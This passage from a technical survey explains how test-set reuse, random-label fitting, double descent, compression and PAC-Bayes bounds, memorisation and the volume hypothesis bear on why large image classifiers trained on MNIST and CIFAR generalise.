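| Challenge model D | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82 | 1.08 |
| Challenge model B | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Kernel SVM | 1.47 | 1.80 |
| MLP | 1.61 | 2.02 |
| Nearest neighbour | 2.95 | 3.19 |

Every model does worse on the recovered digits, but the order hardly changes. VGG-11 swaps places with ResNet-18, and LeNet-5 with challenge model B. The two models in each pair differ by only four errors on the standard test set, which is too few to rank them.

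Models score almost the same on the original 10,000 images and on Yadav and Bottou's reconstructed versions of them, so the reconstruction does not explain the higher errors. Chance may explain part of the rise. All ten models use the same standard test set, and if it happens to be slightly easy, all their errors on it will be lower, so the ten increases are not independent evidence. For the MLP, however, the increase is almost three standard deviations, which is a lot for chance alone.

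The results only weakly fit the expectation that overfitting to the test set should affect heavily tuned methods most. Nearest neighbour, which has almost nothing to tune, has the smallest proportional increase in error (8%), and VGG-11 has the largest (43%). But ResNet-18's error rises by only 24%, about as much as the MLP's. Yadav and Bottou conclude that reusing the test set does real damage, but far less than many had feared.

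### A new test set for CIFAR-10

Nobody had set aside spare test images for CIFAR-10, so Recht and colleagues repeated the process that created it:

1. They matched each CIFAR-10 image to its original in 80 Million Tiny Images to find the search term behind it, such as "stealth bomber" for an airplane.
2. They took the 25 most common terms for each class, which cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10.
3. One researcher followed the original instructions for labellers and picked about 9,000 new candidates for these terms. A second researcher removed unclear ones.
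4. They drew about 2,000 images in the same proportions as the original terms and removed near-duplicates, including any of the original CIFAR-10 images.

They ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up with more models, found that accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points. The table lists seven of the models, with the newest and most accurate at the top. "Random features" is an older method that trains only the last layer of a network.

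| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Error ratio, new to original | Drop on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with learned augmentation | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.45 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 | 93.0 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 0.42 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 0.47 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 2.3 | 0.47 |
| VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 | 2.2 | 0.44 |
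| cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 11.0 | 2.0 | 0.45 |
| Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 1.9 | 0.45 |

The models keep almost the same order. Across all the models, the relation is close to a straight line:

new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7.

The slope is greater than 1, so each point gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new one. Recht and colleagues take this as evidence against overfitting to the test images, because overfitting should have made the gains on new data shrink with later models.

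That argument depends on the scale. Later models lose fewer percentage points, but their errors multiply by a larger factor, 2.8 for the best model against 1.9 for random features. The probit scale in the last column offers a way out. It comes from a simple model in which each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill s, and the probability of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the accuracy is

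Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Applying the inverse of Φ to an accuracy therefore gives a number that rises in a straight line with skill. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier should drop by the same amount on this scale.

The drops in the last column are nearly equal, with the best model and random features both losing 0.45. On this reading, later models are neither more robust nor more overfitted than earlier ones, and the new test set is harder for all of them. Recht and colleagues offer the difficulty model as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

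### Overfitting or harder images?

Accuracy may be lower on a new test set because the models are fitted to the old test images, because the new images come from a slightly different population, or because chance produced a hard sample. Chance is the easiest to exclude, because the confidence interval for accuracy on the new test set is only about 1 to 2 percentage points either way.

In 2018, Recht and colleagues tested several explanations for the drop in accuracy. By their count, near-duplicates could account for at most 1 point of it. Retuning a VGG network's learning rate, dropout and weight decay for the new images raised its accuracy on them by only 0.6 points.

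They also divided the training set into five parts and tested on each part in turn, after training on the other four parts and the original test images. VGG scored 93.5% to 94.0%, compared with 93.0% on the official test set. Wide ResNet and Shake-Shake with Cutout also did at least as well as on the official test set. A design fitted to the 10,000 official test images should have done worse on these other images, so this seems to be the most direct evidence that selection had not fitted these three models to the official test images in particular.

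Harder images are a better-supported explanation. Recht and colleagues assembled three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs, varying only how many workers had to agree that an image showed its class. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the images with the most agreement and 11.8 points lower on the set that best matched the original selection rate. A small change in how people choose correctly labelled images can therefore shift scores by about 14 points.

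Barz and Denzler's replacement images for CIFAR-10 were about as hard for ResNet-110 as Recht and colleagues' new test set. The network design misclassified at least 15% of the replacements and 14.8% of the new test set. The two teams had collected their images independently from the same source. The new images may be harder because the original labellers had already taken many of the clearest pictures, although Recht and colleagues kept their set small to avoid this problem. In a small test, the new images that were hardest for the models did not seem harder for people.

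When Recht and colleagues added half of the new images to the training set, VGG's accuracy on the other half hardly changed (85.1% and 85.4% in two attempts, compared with 84.9%). This is some evidence against the new images coming from a clearly different population, because training on some of them should then have helped. But the 1,010 extra images are only 2% of the training set, so the test could have missed an effect.

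If overfitting lowered every model's score by about the same amount, the ranking would not change. Recht and colleagues could not rule this out, and noted that doing so would probably require spare images from exactly the same population. MNIST has such images, and error rose by at most 0.41 points on them.

Researchers have proposed several reasons why so much reuse did so little damage:

- Models tested on the same images share many errors, so a comparison between them is more reliable than either score.
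- Researchers mostly build on a result only when it beats the previous best. Blum and Hardt proved that a competition which reveals only such improvements can withstand a very large number of entries.
- Nearly all the competing networks learn by similar training methods from the same images, so they may differ too little for selection to exploit the test set's peculiarities.

In a 2025 essay, Hardt concludes that model rankings replicate surprisingly well from one dataset to another, but accuracies do not, even between similar datasets. A score of 93% on CIFAR-10 is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy on other small photographs of the same ten classes, but a model with a clear lead over another usually keeps that lead.

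Fresh images from the same source cannot reveal every kind of overfitting. Hardt's 2025 book describes the concern that researchers build models that exploit artefacts of the data. If CIFAR's labellers favoured centred objects or consistently mislabelled certain animals, the training set, the test set and a careful replication would all have the same bias, and a model that relied on it would score well on all three.

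## What have these datasets shown about why very large networks generalise?

Many of the networks in these comparisons have far more weights than there are training images, and can classify every training image correctly. Statisticians long took a perfect fit as a bad sign. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR contradicted that warning and ruled out some obvious explanations for why large networks generalise well.

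### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one and trained several networks on the relabelled data, using the same settings as for the true labels. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of networks trained without data augmentation or weight decay. Inception is a convolutional design that applies filters of different sizes side by side. Batch normalisation rescales each layer's outputs during training.

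| Network | Parameters | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small Inception, no batch normalisation | 1.65 million | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| MLP, 3 hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| MLP, 1 hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

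All five networks also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. Fitting random labels took longer, but only by a small constant factor. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label. Test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, towards the 90% expected from guessing. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of 1.28 million random labels.

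A short construction shows why fitting arbitrary labels takes so few parameters. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can give any n different inputs of d numbers any outputs whatever:

1. Choose d weights that reduce each image to a single number, so that no two images get the same number, and sort the images by it.
2. Give the network n hidden units. Unit j outputs zero up to a threshold just below image j's number, and rises in a straight line after that.
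3. Set the output weights one at a time. The first gives image 1 its label. The second corrects image 2 without affecting image 1, because unit 2 is still at zero there. Continue to image n.

For CIFAR-10 this takes about 103,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in any network in the table. The experiment shows that gradient descent finds a solution, though not necessarily this one.

The result matters because of what it implies for classical learning theory, which limits test error by adding a penalty for capacity to the training error. One measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that a model family can label in every possible way. Another, Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family can fit random labels on the given images. The argument against them runs as follows:

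1. With random labels, the small Inception network has a training error of 0% and a test error of about 90%. Any penalty that makes the limit valid must therefore be at least 90 points.
2. The penalty depends on the model family, the number of images and perhaps the images themselves, but not on the labels.
3. With the true labels, all of these are the same, so the penalty is still at least 90 points.
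4. The penalty therefore cannot explain why the test error with true labels is only about 14%.

The same objection applies to uniform stability, which measures how much a training algorithm's output can change when one example changes, whatever the labels are.

The argument doesn't rule out explanations in which the second premise is false. The weights a network learns from true labels may be smaller, or easier to compress, than those it learns from random labels, and a measure based on the trained weights can reflect that difference. The experiment also doesn't show that networks memorise true labels the way they must memorise random ones.

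Very large networks can generalise without explicit regularisation, so it does not explain why they generalise. On CIFAR-10, random cropping and weight decay together raised a small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, while replacing the network with an MLP lowered accuracy by more than 30 points. Regularisation mattered more on ImageNet, where removing it reduced accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, but guessing would give only 0.1%.

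MNIST alone would have sufficed, because to make this argument it is enough to show that one network can fit random labels and also do well when trained on true ones. *Towards Quantifying Intrinsic Generalization of Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) reports the same contrast for networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, with validation accuracy of about 90% for true labels and 10% for random ones.

### Double descent

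The interpolation threshold is the model size at which a network can just fit all its training data. In classical theory, test error first falls as a model grows towards this size, because the model can represent more of the real pattern, and then rises, because the model also fits chance patterns in the training set. Belkin and colleagues found that the error often falls again beyond the threshold, and called the whole curve double descent.

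The clearest example from these datasets is a two-layer network with random, fixed weights in the first layer, so training changes only the last layer. When the network was trained on 10,000 MNIST digits, its test error peaked at 10,000 random features, where it classified no better than chance. With more features, the error fell below its lowest value before the peak. The kernel method that corresponds to infinitely many features had the lowest error.

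A single training example shows how extra features can help. Suppose its label is 1 and the model has one feature, which equals 0.1 for this example. The weight must be 10, so a new example with a feature value of 0.5 gets a prediction of 5. If the model has a second feature, which equals 1 for the training example, many pairs of weights fit, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares is about 0.1 and 0.99. A small change in either feature then has little effect on the prediction. At the threshold, only one set of weights fits the data, however extreme it is, but beyond the threshold many sets fit, and training can end at a moderate one. Belkin and colleagues saw this on MNIST, where the size of the weights peaked at the threshold and then fell.

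They found similar curves for fully connected networks and for random forests, which average many decision trees. The peak is easy to miss in neural networks because it covers a narrow range of sizes and small networks train unreliably. The researchers therefore started each network below the threshold from the trained weights of a smaller one. They could still see the peak without this step, but the results varied much more.

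Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether the peak appears without added label noise (training labels deliberately replaced with random ones). Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, trained convolutional networks of many widths on both CIFAR datasets. Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, repeated parts of that work and added MNIST.

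| Network and data | No added noise | Added noise | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 4,000 MNIST digits, squared loss | peak | | Belkin and colleagues |
| MLP, 4,000 MNIST digits, cross-entropy loss | steady fall | peak at 10% and 20% | Gu and colleagues |
| Five-layer CNN, CIFAR-10 | no peak | peak at 10% and 20% | Nakkiran and colleagues |
| Five-layer CNN, CIFAR-10 | peak | higher peak at 10% and 20% | Gu and colleagues |
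| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | plateau | peak from 5% | Nakkiran and colleagues |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | peak | peak at 10% and 20% | Nakkiran and colleagues |

Gu and colleagues attribute the peak they found on CIFAR-10 without added noise to errors already in the dataset's labels. This seems doubtful, because Nakkiran and colleagues saw no peak on the same data, and Northcutt and colleagues confirmed wrong labels for only about 0.5% of the test set, although the true figure is probably higher. Gu's and Nakkiran's groups used networks and training schedules that differ in several details, which may matter more than the label errors.

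Label noise makes the peak in test error more visible because it makes the predictions of medium-sized networks vary more from one training set to another. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) splits test error into bias, the error of the average prediction over many training sets, and variance, the spread of predictions around that average. As networks get wider, bias falls steadily, while variance rises and then falls. Without label noise, the rise in variance is usually too small to outweigh the fall in bias, so test error keeps falling. Label noise enlarges the rise in variance until test error rises too.

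Nakkiran and colleagues don't regard label noise as essential. In their view it stands in for anything that makes the data hard for the model to describe, which would explain why CIFAR-100 needs none. They define the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches a training error near zero, and propose that the peak appears where this number matches the size of the training set. Because the definition covers the whole procedure, it makes several further predictions:

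- Longer training raises the effective complexity, so a large network's test error can fall, rise and fall again during a single run.
- Augmentation and label noise make the training set harder to fit, so they move the peak towards larger networks.
- More training images also move the peak towards larger networks. For some sizes of CNN on CIFAR-10 with label noise, four times as many images did not lower the test error.

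All of these appeared in their experiments. The hypothesis is still imprecise, because Nakkiran and colleagues used a rule of thumb to set 10% as the cut-off for "near zero" and could not say how wide the critical range of sizes should be. The rise and fall within a single run also seems to need noise. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) found it for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the standard width and above when more than 2.5% of the labels were random, but did not find it at any width when fewer labels were random.

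Stopping training at the lowest validation error usually removes the peak in test error, because the network never fits all its training data. Nakkiran and colleagues found one exception, ResNets on CIFAR-100 without added noise. Early stopping also limits what the Fashion-MNIST comparison by Jalili Torkamani and colleagues can show about double descent. They ended each run once validation loss had failed to improve for three epochs, so their networks probably never reached the regime where double descent appears. Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent on Fashion-MNIST with random features, with the peak again where the number of features matched the number of training images.

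### Where the threshold lies

With squared loss, a network must match a target number for each class, usually 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Fitting n examples with K classes therefore means satisfying n × K equations, and Belkin and colleagues found the threshold at about n × K parameters. For 4,000 MNIST digits, this is 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units.

Greydanus found the same threshold with squared loss on MNIST-1D. But with negative log-likelihood loss (the usual cross-entropy), the threshold was at n parameters, whatever the number of classes. This is probably because cross-entropy only requires the correct class to score higher than the others, which many different outputs satisfy. A convolutional network had its peak in the same place, but the peak was much less pronounced.

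Results from other datasets roughly fit this observation. When Gu and colleagues trained networks with cross-entropy on 4,000 MNIST digits, training error approached zero at about 15 hidden units, or about 12,000 parameters. That is three times the number of training examples (n) but well below n × K, where K is the number of classes. The different loss function may also explain why they saw no peak on MNIST without noise, while Belkin and colleagues did.

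The distinction matters more when there are many classes. Belkin and colleagues used the n × K rule to estimate that fitting ImageNet might take about a billion parameters, and concluded that many ImageNet networks were still in the classical regime. Yet Zhang and colleagues trained an Inception network, a design with roughly 24 million parameters, to 99.5% training accuracy on ImageNet without regularisation.

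MNIST alone is enough to show double descent, and the peak in test error is clear when networks are trained with squared loss. With cross-entropy and clean labels, however, error on MNIST falls steadily as networks grow. CIFAR-100 shows that the peak can occur in ordinary training without added label noise.

### What a bound guarantees

A generalisation bound is a guarantee, computed from the training data and the trained model, that the error on new data is very probably below some number. For large networks, the bounds based on VC dimension and Rademacher complexity exceed 100%. Researchers call such bounds vacuous, because the error can never be higher than 100% anyway.

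Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains a type of bound that can do better. Before seeing the data, one gives every possible trained network h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following then holds for all the networks at once:

test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

A network chosen in advance is unlikely to do much better on n random examples than it does in general. Choosing the best of many networks makes it more likely that the chosen one did well by luck, so the formula uses a larger safety margin for networks with a low weight.

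The weight P(h) can be based on the network's compressed file size. A network that compresses to C bits gets a weight of about 2^(−C), so ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69 × C. If a network fits all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and compresses to 10,000 bits, its test error is at most about 26%, with 95% confidence. Storing all 1.65 million parameters of the small Inception network at 32 bits each would give a bound of about 1,900%. The bound falls below 100% only if the network compresses to less than 18 kilobytes, or under a tenth of a bit per parameter.

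This kind of bound avoids the objection from random labels. In *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, a 2021 update of their paper, Zhang and colleagues proposed that a measure cannot explain generalisation if it is the same for true and random labels. Compressed size passes this test. A list of 50,000 random labels from ten classes contains about 166,000 bits of information, and a network that reproduces the list must contain at least as much, so the bound on its error is above 100%. True labels follow patterns, so a much smaller file may be enough to reproduce them.

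PAC-Bayes bounds need even fewer bits because they describe a region of good weights instead of one exact setting. If a network works equally well when its weights change slightly, the weights don't need to be stored precisely. The formula replaces ln(1/P(h)) with a measure of how far the chosen region departs from the prior weighting.

The best CIFAR-10 bound that Wilson cites is from Lotfi and colleagues, who showed in 2022, with at least 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6%. Ordinary networks trained without augmentation have measured errors of about 14%, and ResNet-18 trained with augmentation reaches 6.8%. The bound is therefore tight enough to be informative but much too loose to rank good networks. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy had obtained a non-vacuous bound on MNIST with true labels and a vacuous one with noisy labels.

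Matching the measured error is harder on easier datasets, because a lower error requires the network to compress to fewer bits. If a network makes no training errors, a sharper version of the formula gives a bound of (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/n. For this to equal the measured error, ResNet-18 would have to compress to about 610 bytes on CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 to about 510 bytes on Fashion-MNIST, and VGG-11 to 40 bytes on MNIST. One can partly get round this by using some of the training images to choose the weighting P, and then describing only how the final network differs from what one would predict from those images, but only the remaining images then count towards n.

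MNIST was enough to show that a generalisation bound can distinguish true labels from random ones. But networks make so few errors on MNIST that it is a poor dataset for showing that bounds come close to the networks' actual error rates.

### Which quantities predict the gap?

A bound can rank networks correctly even when it is too loose for its value to be useful. Researchers have therefore also studied which properties of a trained network correlate with a small generalisation gap.

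One comparison by Zhang and colleagues counts against the idea that the size of the weights explains why very large networks generalise. They fitted MNIST exactly with a kernel method that chooses the solution with the smallest norm, and its test error was 1.2%. When they applied a wavelet transform to the images first, the error halved to 0.6%, but the norm rose from about 220 to 390. The two norms belong to different representations of the images, so norm may still help explain generalisation within one representation.

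Flatness is another candidate. A solution is flat if changing its weights slightly hardly raises the training loss. Wilson measures this by effective dimensionality,

N = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α),

where the λᵢ measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions and α is a constant. Directions with λᵢ far above α count as nearly 1 and flat ones as nearly 0, so N is roughly the number of parameters that the data determine. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, N rises with width up to the interpolation threshold and then falls together with the test loss. But flatness depends on how one writes the network down. In many networks, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves every prediction the same and changes the curvature.

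In the largest early test of such candidates, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained over 10,000 convolutional networks and compared more than 40 measures. Many measures based on norms did badly, and some even correlated with generalisation in the wrong direction, while several based on flatness were among the more promising. In 2020, Dziugaite and colleagues applied a stricter criterion, under which a measure had to work even in its worst case when only one training setting changed. None of the measures they tested passed in every case. The 2025 position paper that reported the earlier ResNet-50 result on shuffled MNIST digits also concludes that many generalisation measures are fragile.

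MNIST would have been a weak test of measures meant to predict generalisation, because well-trained networks often differ in test accuracy on it by only a few tenths of a percentage point. That is close to the sampling error of its test set, so even a perfect measure would seem to predict poorly.

### Memorising rare and mislabelled images

A network that fits every training image also fits the unusual and mislabelled ones. Vitaly Feldman proposed in 2019 that this can help the network classify new images. Suppose a class contains many rare varieties, and the training set has one example of each. A learning method has no way to distinguish a mislabelled image from the only example of a real variety. If it ignored the real example, it would misclassify all the test images of that variety, whereas memorising a wrong label causes errors only on images very similar to the mislabelled one.

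Feldman and Zhang tested the idea in 2020 on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They trained thousands of networks on random subsets of each training set, and defined how far a network memorises image i as

P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i).

An image's memorisation value is how much more often networks classify it correctly when it is in the training set than when it isn't. If the rates are 95% and 20%, the value is 0.75. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, many images had high values, and removing them from the training set lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number at random. Training on some memorised images made networks more likely to classify particular test images correctly, and those test images often looked very similar to the memorised ones.

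Memorisation helped least on MNIST, which has about 6,000 training images per class, compared with 500 in CIFAR-100, and whose images vary in fewer ways. Yadav and Bottou's nearest-neighbour classifier labels 97% of test digits correctly, so if one training digit is missing, another similar one can usually replace it. Someone who studied only MNIST could reasonably have concluded that memorisation neither harms nor helps generalisation. CIFAR-100 may overstate the benefit, because some of its test images nearly duplicate training images.

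This explains why memorising correct labels helps, but not why memorising wrong ones does so little harm. To investigate, Gu and colleagues used the networks' internal features to find the correctly labelled training images most similar to each mislabelled one. For MLPs on MNIST, most of these similar images belonged to the mislabelled image's original class in about 70% of cases for networks near the threshold, and in almost all cases for much larger networks. The large networks had apparently kept each false label as an isolated exception among correctly labelled digits.

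On CIFAR-10 the pattern was weaker for a five-layer CNN, where the share recovered only to about 60% in the largest networks. For ResNet-18 the pattern reversed, and the share fell to zero beyond the threshold because the nearest neighbours of mislabelled images had the false class instead. Yet ResNet-18's test error also fell beyond its peak, so isolation in feature space cannot be the general explanation, although it would have looked like one from MNIST alone.

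### Is any of this peculiar to neural networks?

Wilson argues that neither double descent nor success after a perfect fit is special to deep learning, or especially mysterious. His main example is a polynomial of very high order with the loss

data fit + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1,

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. The penalty grows with the order of the term, so the polynomial uses high-order terms only if the data require them. On points along a straight line it gives a straight line, and on pure noise it can still pass through every point. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias: the model can represent almost anything but prefers simple solutions. A convolutional network's locality is a hard bias by comparison, because it rules other functions out.

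Models other than neural networks show similar behaviour. A Gaussian process, a kernel method that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, can exactly fit CIFAR-10 with some labels randomised and still generalise reasonably, though its performance falls steadily as more labels are randomised. Wilson also cites work that reproduced the effect with logistic regression on MNIST. Random forests show double descent, which physicists had described for simple models by 1989. Wilson adds that compression and PAC-Bayes bounds already cover these cases, so no new theory of generalisation was needed.

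Wilson also doubts that stochastic gradient descent is the main reason for good generalisation. Networks have done nearly as well after training on all the images at once, without the randomness of small batches. In one experiment, researchers drew weights at random until some fit the training data, and these networks also generalised competitively. In Wilson's account, larger networks have more weight settings that perform badly on new data, but the number of good, flat settings grows even faster.

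A kernel method on MNIST is enough to remove the puzzle of how any model can fit noise and still predict well. Zhang and colleagues' kernel method fit the training data exactly and had a test error of 1.2%, lower than that of Yadav and Bottou's MLP. But MNIST alone would have made neural networks look much less distinctive than they are. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of kernel had a test error of 46%, compared with 14% for the small Inception network. Both fit the training data perfectly, so their ability to do so without harming their predictions cannot explain the 32-point difference.

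Wilson accepts that neural networks are distinctive in their representation learning, the ability to learn which images count as similar. Zhang and colleagues had made a related point in their 2021 update, writing that theories of overparameterised linear models do not explain the power of nonlinear ones. The disagreement is therefore partly about which question should be called "generalisation".

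Wilson's position faces a harder problem because a bound based on compression starts from the trained network. It shows that a network will generalise if it compresses to a small enough file and has a low training error, but it doesn't explain why training produces such networks. Wilson says it is an open question why larger networks seem to tend towards compressible solutions.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue for a "mechanics" of learning that follows the training process and values accurate predictions of the average case over guarantees for the worst one. One example is the method for predicting kernel learning curves by Karkada and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2026 paper. It estimates the test error itself, whereas a bound gives only an upper limit. Nobody yet has a comparably complete calculation from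 the raw images for deep networks that learn their own features on CIFAR-10.

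## Do networks prefer simple functions, and does the preference come from architecture or training?

Compression bounds do not explain why training finds a simple function when an enormous number of functions fit the training images equally well. Most of the weight settings that fit the images may produce simple functions, so that almost any search would find one. Alternatively, simple functions may be rare among the fits, and gradient descent may favour them. On tiny two-class versions of MNIST, the architecture alone makes networks much more accurate than guessing, and good training then removes most of the remaining errors.

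### The volume hypothesis

Suppose we draw every weight of a network at random from a fixed distribution. Let P(f) be the probability that the resulting network computes the function f. P(f) is the share of weight space that f occupies, or its volume. Among the weights that fit a training set S, the share belonging to f is

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

if f labels every training image correctly, and zero otherwise. Here P(S) is the probability that random weights fit S. According to the volume hypothesis, most of P(f | S) belongs to simple functions that generalise well. The hypothesis does not involve gradient descent at all. The rival claim, that gradient descent has an implicit bias towards such functions, concerns how often training ends at f, which could differ greatly from P(f | S).

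A small example shows why simple functions might occupy more volume. An MLP for MNIST could have ten hidden units and one output. If a function needs only two of the hidden units, the other eight can have output weights of zero. Their 8 × 785 = 6,280 incoming weights and biases can then take any value without changing the function, which isn't possible when the function needs all ten units.

In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) turned this idea into a theorem for ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs. Networks with some weights exactly zero occupy no volume when weights vary continuously, so the proof has to show that small changes to every weight preserve the function. Suppose a network of width w and depth d produces the labels, and we draw a larger network of width W and depth D uniformly from all those that fit n noiseless examples. The larger network's error on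 new examples is then very likely to be below wdWD/n, up to constant and logarithmic factors. With w = 10, d = 2 and W = 1,000, wdWD is about a fiftieth of the larger network's number of weights. The bound still grows with W, so it doesn't explain why wider networks often do better.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured P(f), the probability that random weights produce the function f, in a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. The 128 possible inputs allow 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. They drew random weights up to 10¹⁰ times. Some functions appeared many times, whereas even one repeat would be very unlikely if all functions were equally likely. The fitted curve implies that P(f) varies over 39 orders of magnitude.

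The common functions were simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured complexity by writing each function's 128 outputs as a string and computing the string's Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low if the string consists of repeated pieces. A function that copies its first input gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, whereas a typical random function gives a string with no pattern. Other measures of complexity gave similar results.

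### Guess and check

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested the volume hypothesis by removing gradient descent from the experiment. Their procedure, guess and check, has four steps:

1. Reduce a dataset to two classes and take a handful of training images.
2. Draw all the network's weights at random.
3. Keep the network if it classifies every training image correctly, and discard it otherwise.
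4. Repeat until there are enough networks, then compare their test accuracy with that of networks trained on the same images.

Chiang and colleagues found that, with few training images, guess-and-check and other gradient-free methods reached test accuracy comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent, and concluded that the optimiser's bias is only a secondary effect. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020) had already reported some evidence for this. One convolutional network generalised far better than a linear model when trained with each of 13 methods, two of which did not use gradients in the usual way.

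Guess and check works only on tiny training sets because random weights almost never fit a large one. Random guesses label n two-class images correctly with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is 1 in 65,536 for 16 images and about 1 in 4 billion for 32. Networks with a useful bias can succeed more often than this, but the number of draws needed still grows exponentially with n.

Valle Pérez and colleagues' generalisation bounds can be used to estimate roughly how often random weights would fit a larger training set. They divided each dataset's ten classes into two groups of five and used 10,000 training images. Their bound for a four-layer convolutional network implies that random weights would fit the MNIST labels about once in 10⁶⁰⁰ draws. Coin tosses would match the labels once in 10³⁰¹⁰ tries, so the network is strongly biased towards the true labels, but no computer could find a fit by drawing weights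 at random. On CIFAR-10, the estimate is once in about 10²⁸⁷⁰ draws, which is much closer to the rate for coin tosses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and collected 2,000 LeNets with each method. They found that Chiang and colleagues had put gradient descent at a disadvantage.

| How the weights were found | Average test accuracy (%) |
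|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8 |
| Gradient descent, starting weights uniform between −1 and 1 | 83.6 |
| Gradient descent, standard starting weights | 96.3 |

Chiang and colleagues had started training from weights between −1 and 1, which are unusually large. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is close to zero once the network classifies all 16 images correctly. The gradients then become tiny and training practically stops. The range of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because multiplying a ReLU network's weights by a positive constant in every layer rescales its outputs without changing its decisions.

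Guessing labels at random would give about 50% accuracy. The architecture therefore accounts for 33 of the 46 points by which a well-trained network beats guessing, but training removes more than three quarters of the errors that random fitting networks make. Peleg and Hein also ran gradient descent starting from networks found by guess and check. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but further training improved almost all of them on test images. The functions that good training reaches must therefore occupy only a small part of the fitting volume.

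### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network. They tested LeNet, an MLP and a small ResNet on the digits 0 and 7 from MNIST and on birds and ships from CIFAR-10. For each training set size, they collected 100 networks per method that fit the training images, and they repeated this with four different sets of images.

Widening the networks improved those trained by gradient descent but left the random ones about the same. The share of random weights that fitted the data also hardly changed. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to training. Widening also tended to move the decision boundary further from the images in trained networks, but only slightly in random ones.

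Chiang and colleagues had concluded instead that widening a network enlarges the volume of good solutions. They compared networks with similar training loss, after dividing each network's outputs by the product of its layers' weight norms. When Peleg and Hein divided by the steepest slope of the output at any training or test image, the trend reversed. Average test accuracy is safer evidence here because it doesn't depend on how one rescales the loss.

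Adding layers had the opposite effect. Random networks did worse, and trained networks did worse or stayed the same. Random weights also fitted the training images less often in deeper networks, which suggests that these networks compute more complex functions. Because both methods did worse, Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, and deep ResNets do well on the full CIFAR-10 training set, where guess and check is impossible.

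Peleg and Hein's narrowest networks reached good test accuracy when trained on 400 images. Weights that generalise well therefore exist in narrow networks too, but gradient descent does not find them from a few dozen images or fewer. Width may matter partly because current optimisers need it to find such weights from so little data.

### Ten thousand training images

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) used an approximation to avoid the computation needed to guess weights. An infinitely wide network with random weights is a Gaussian process, so one can sample its predictions conditional on the training data without drawing any weights. The task was to separate odd from even MNIST digits, using 10,000 training images and an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,024 units.

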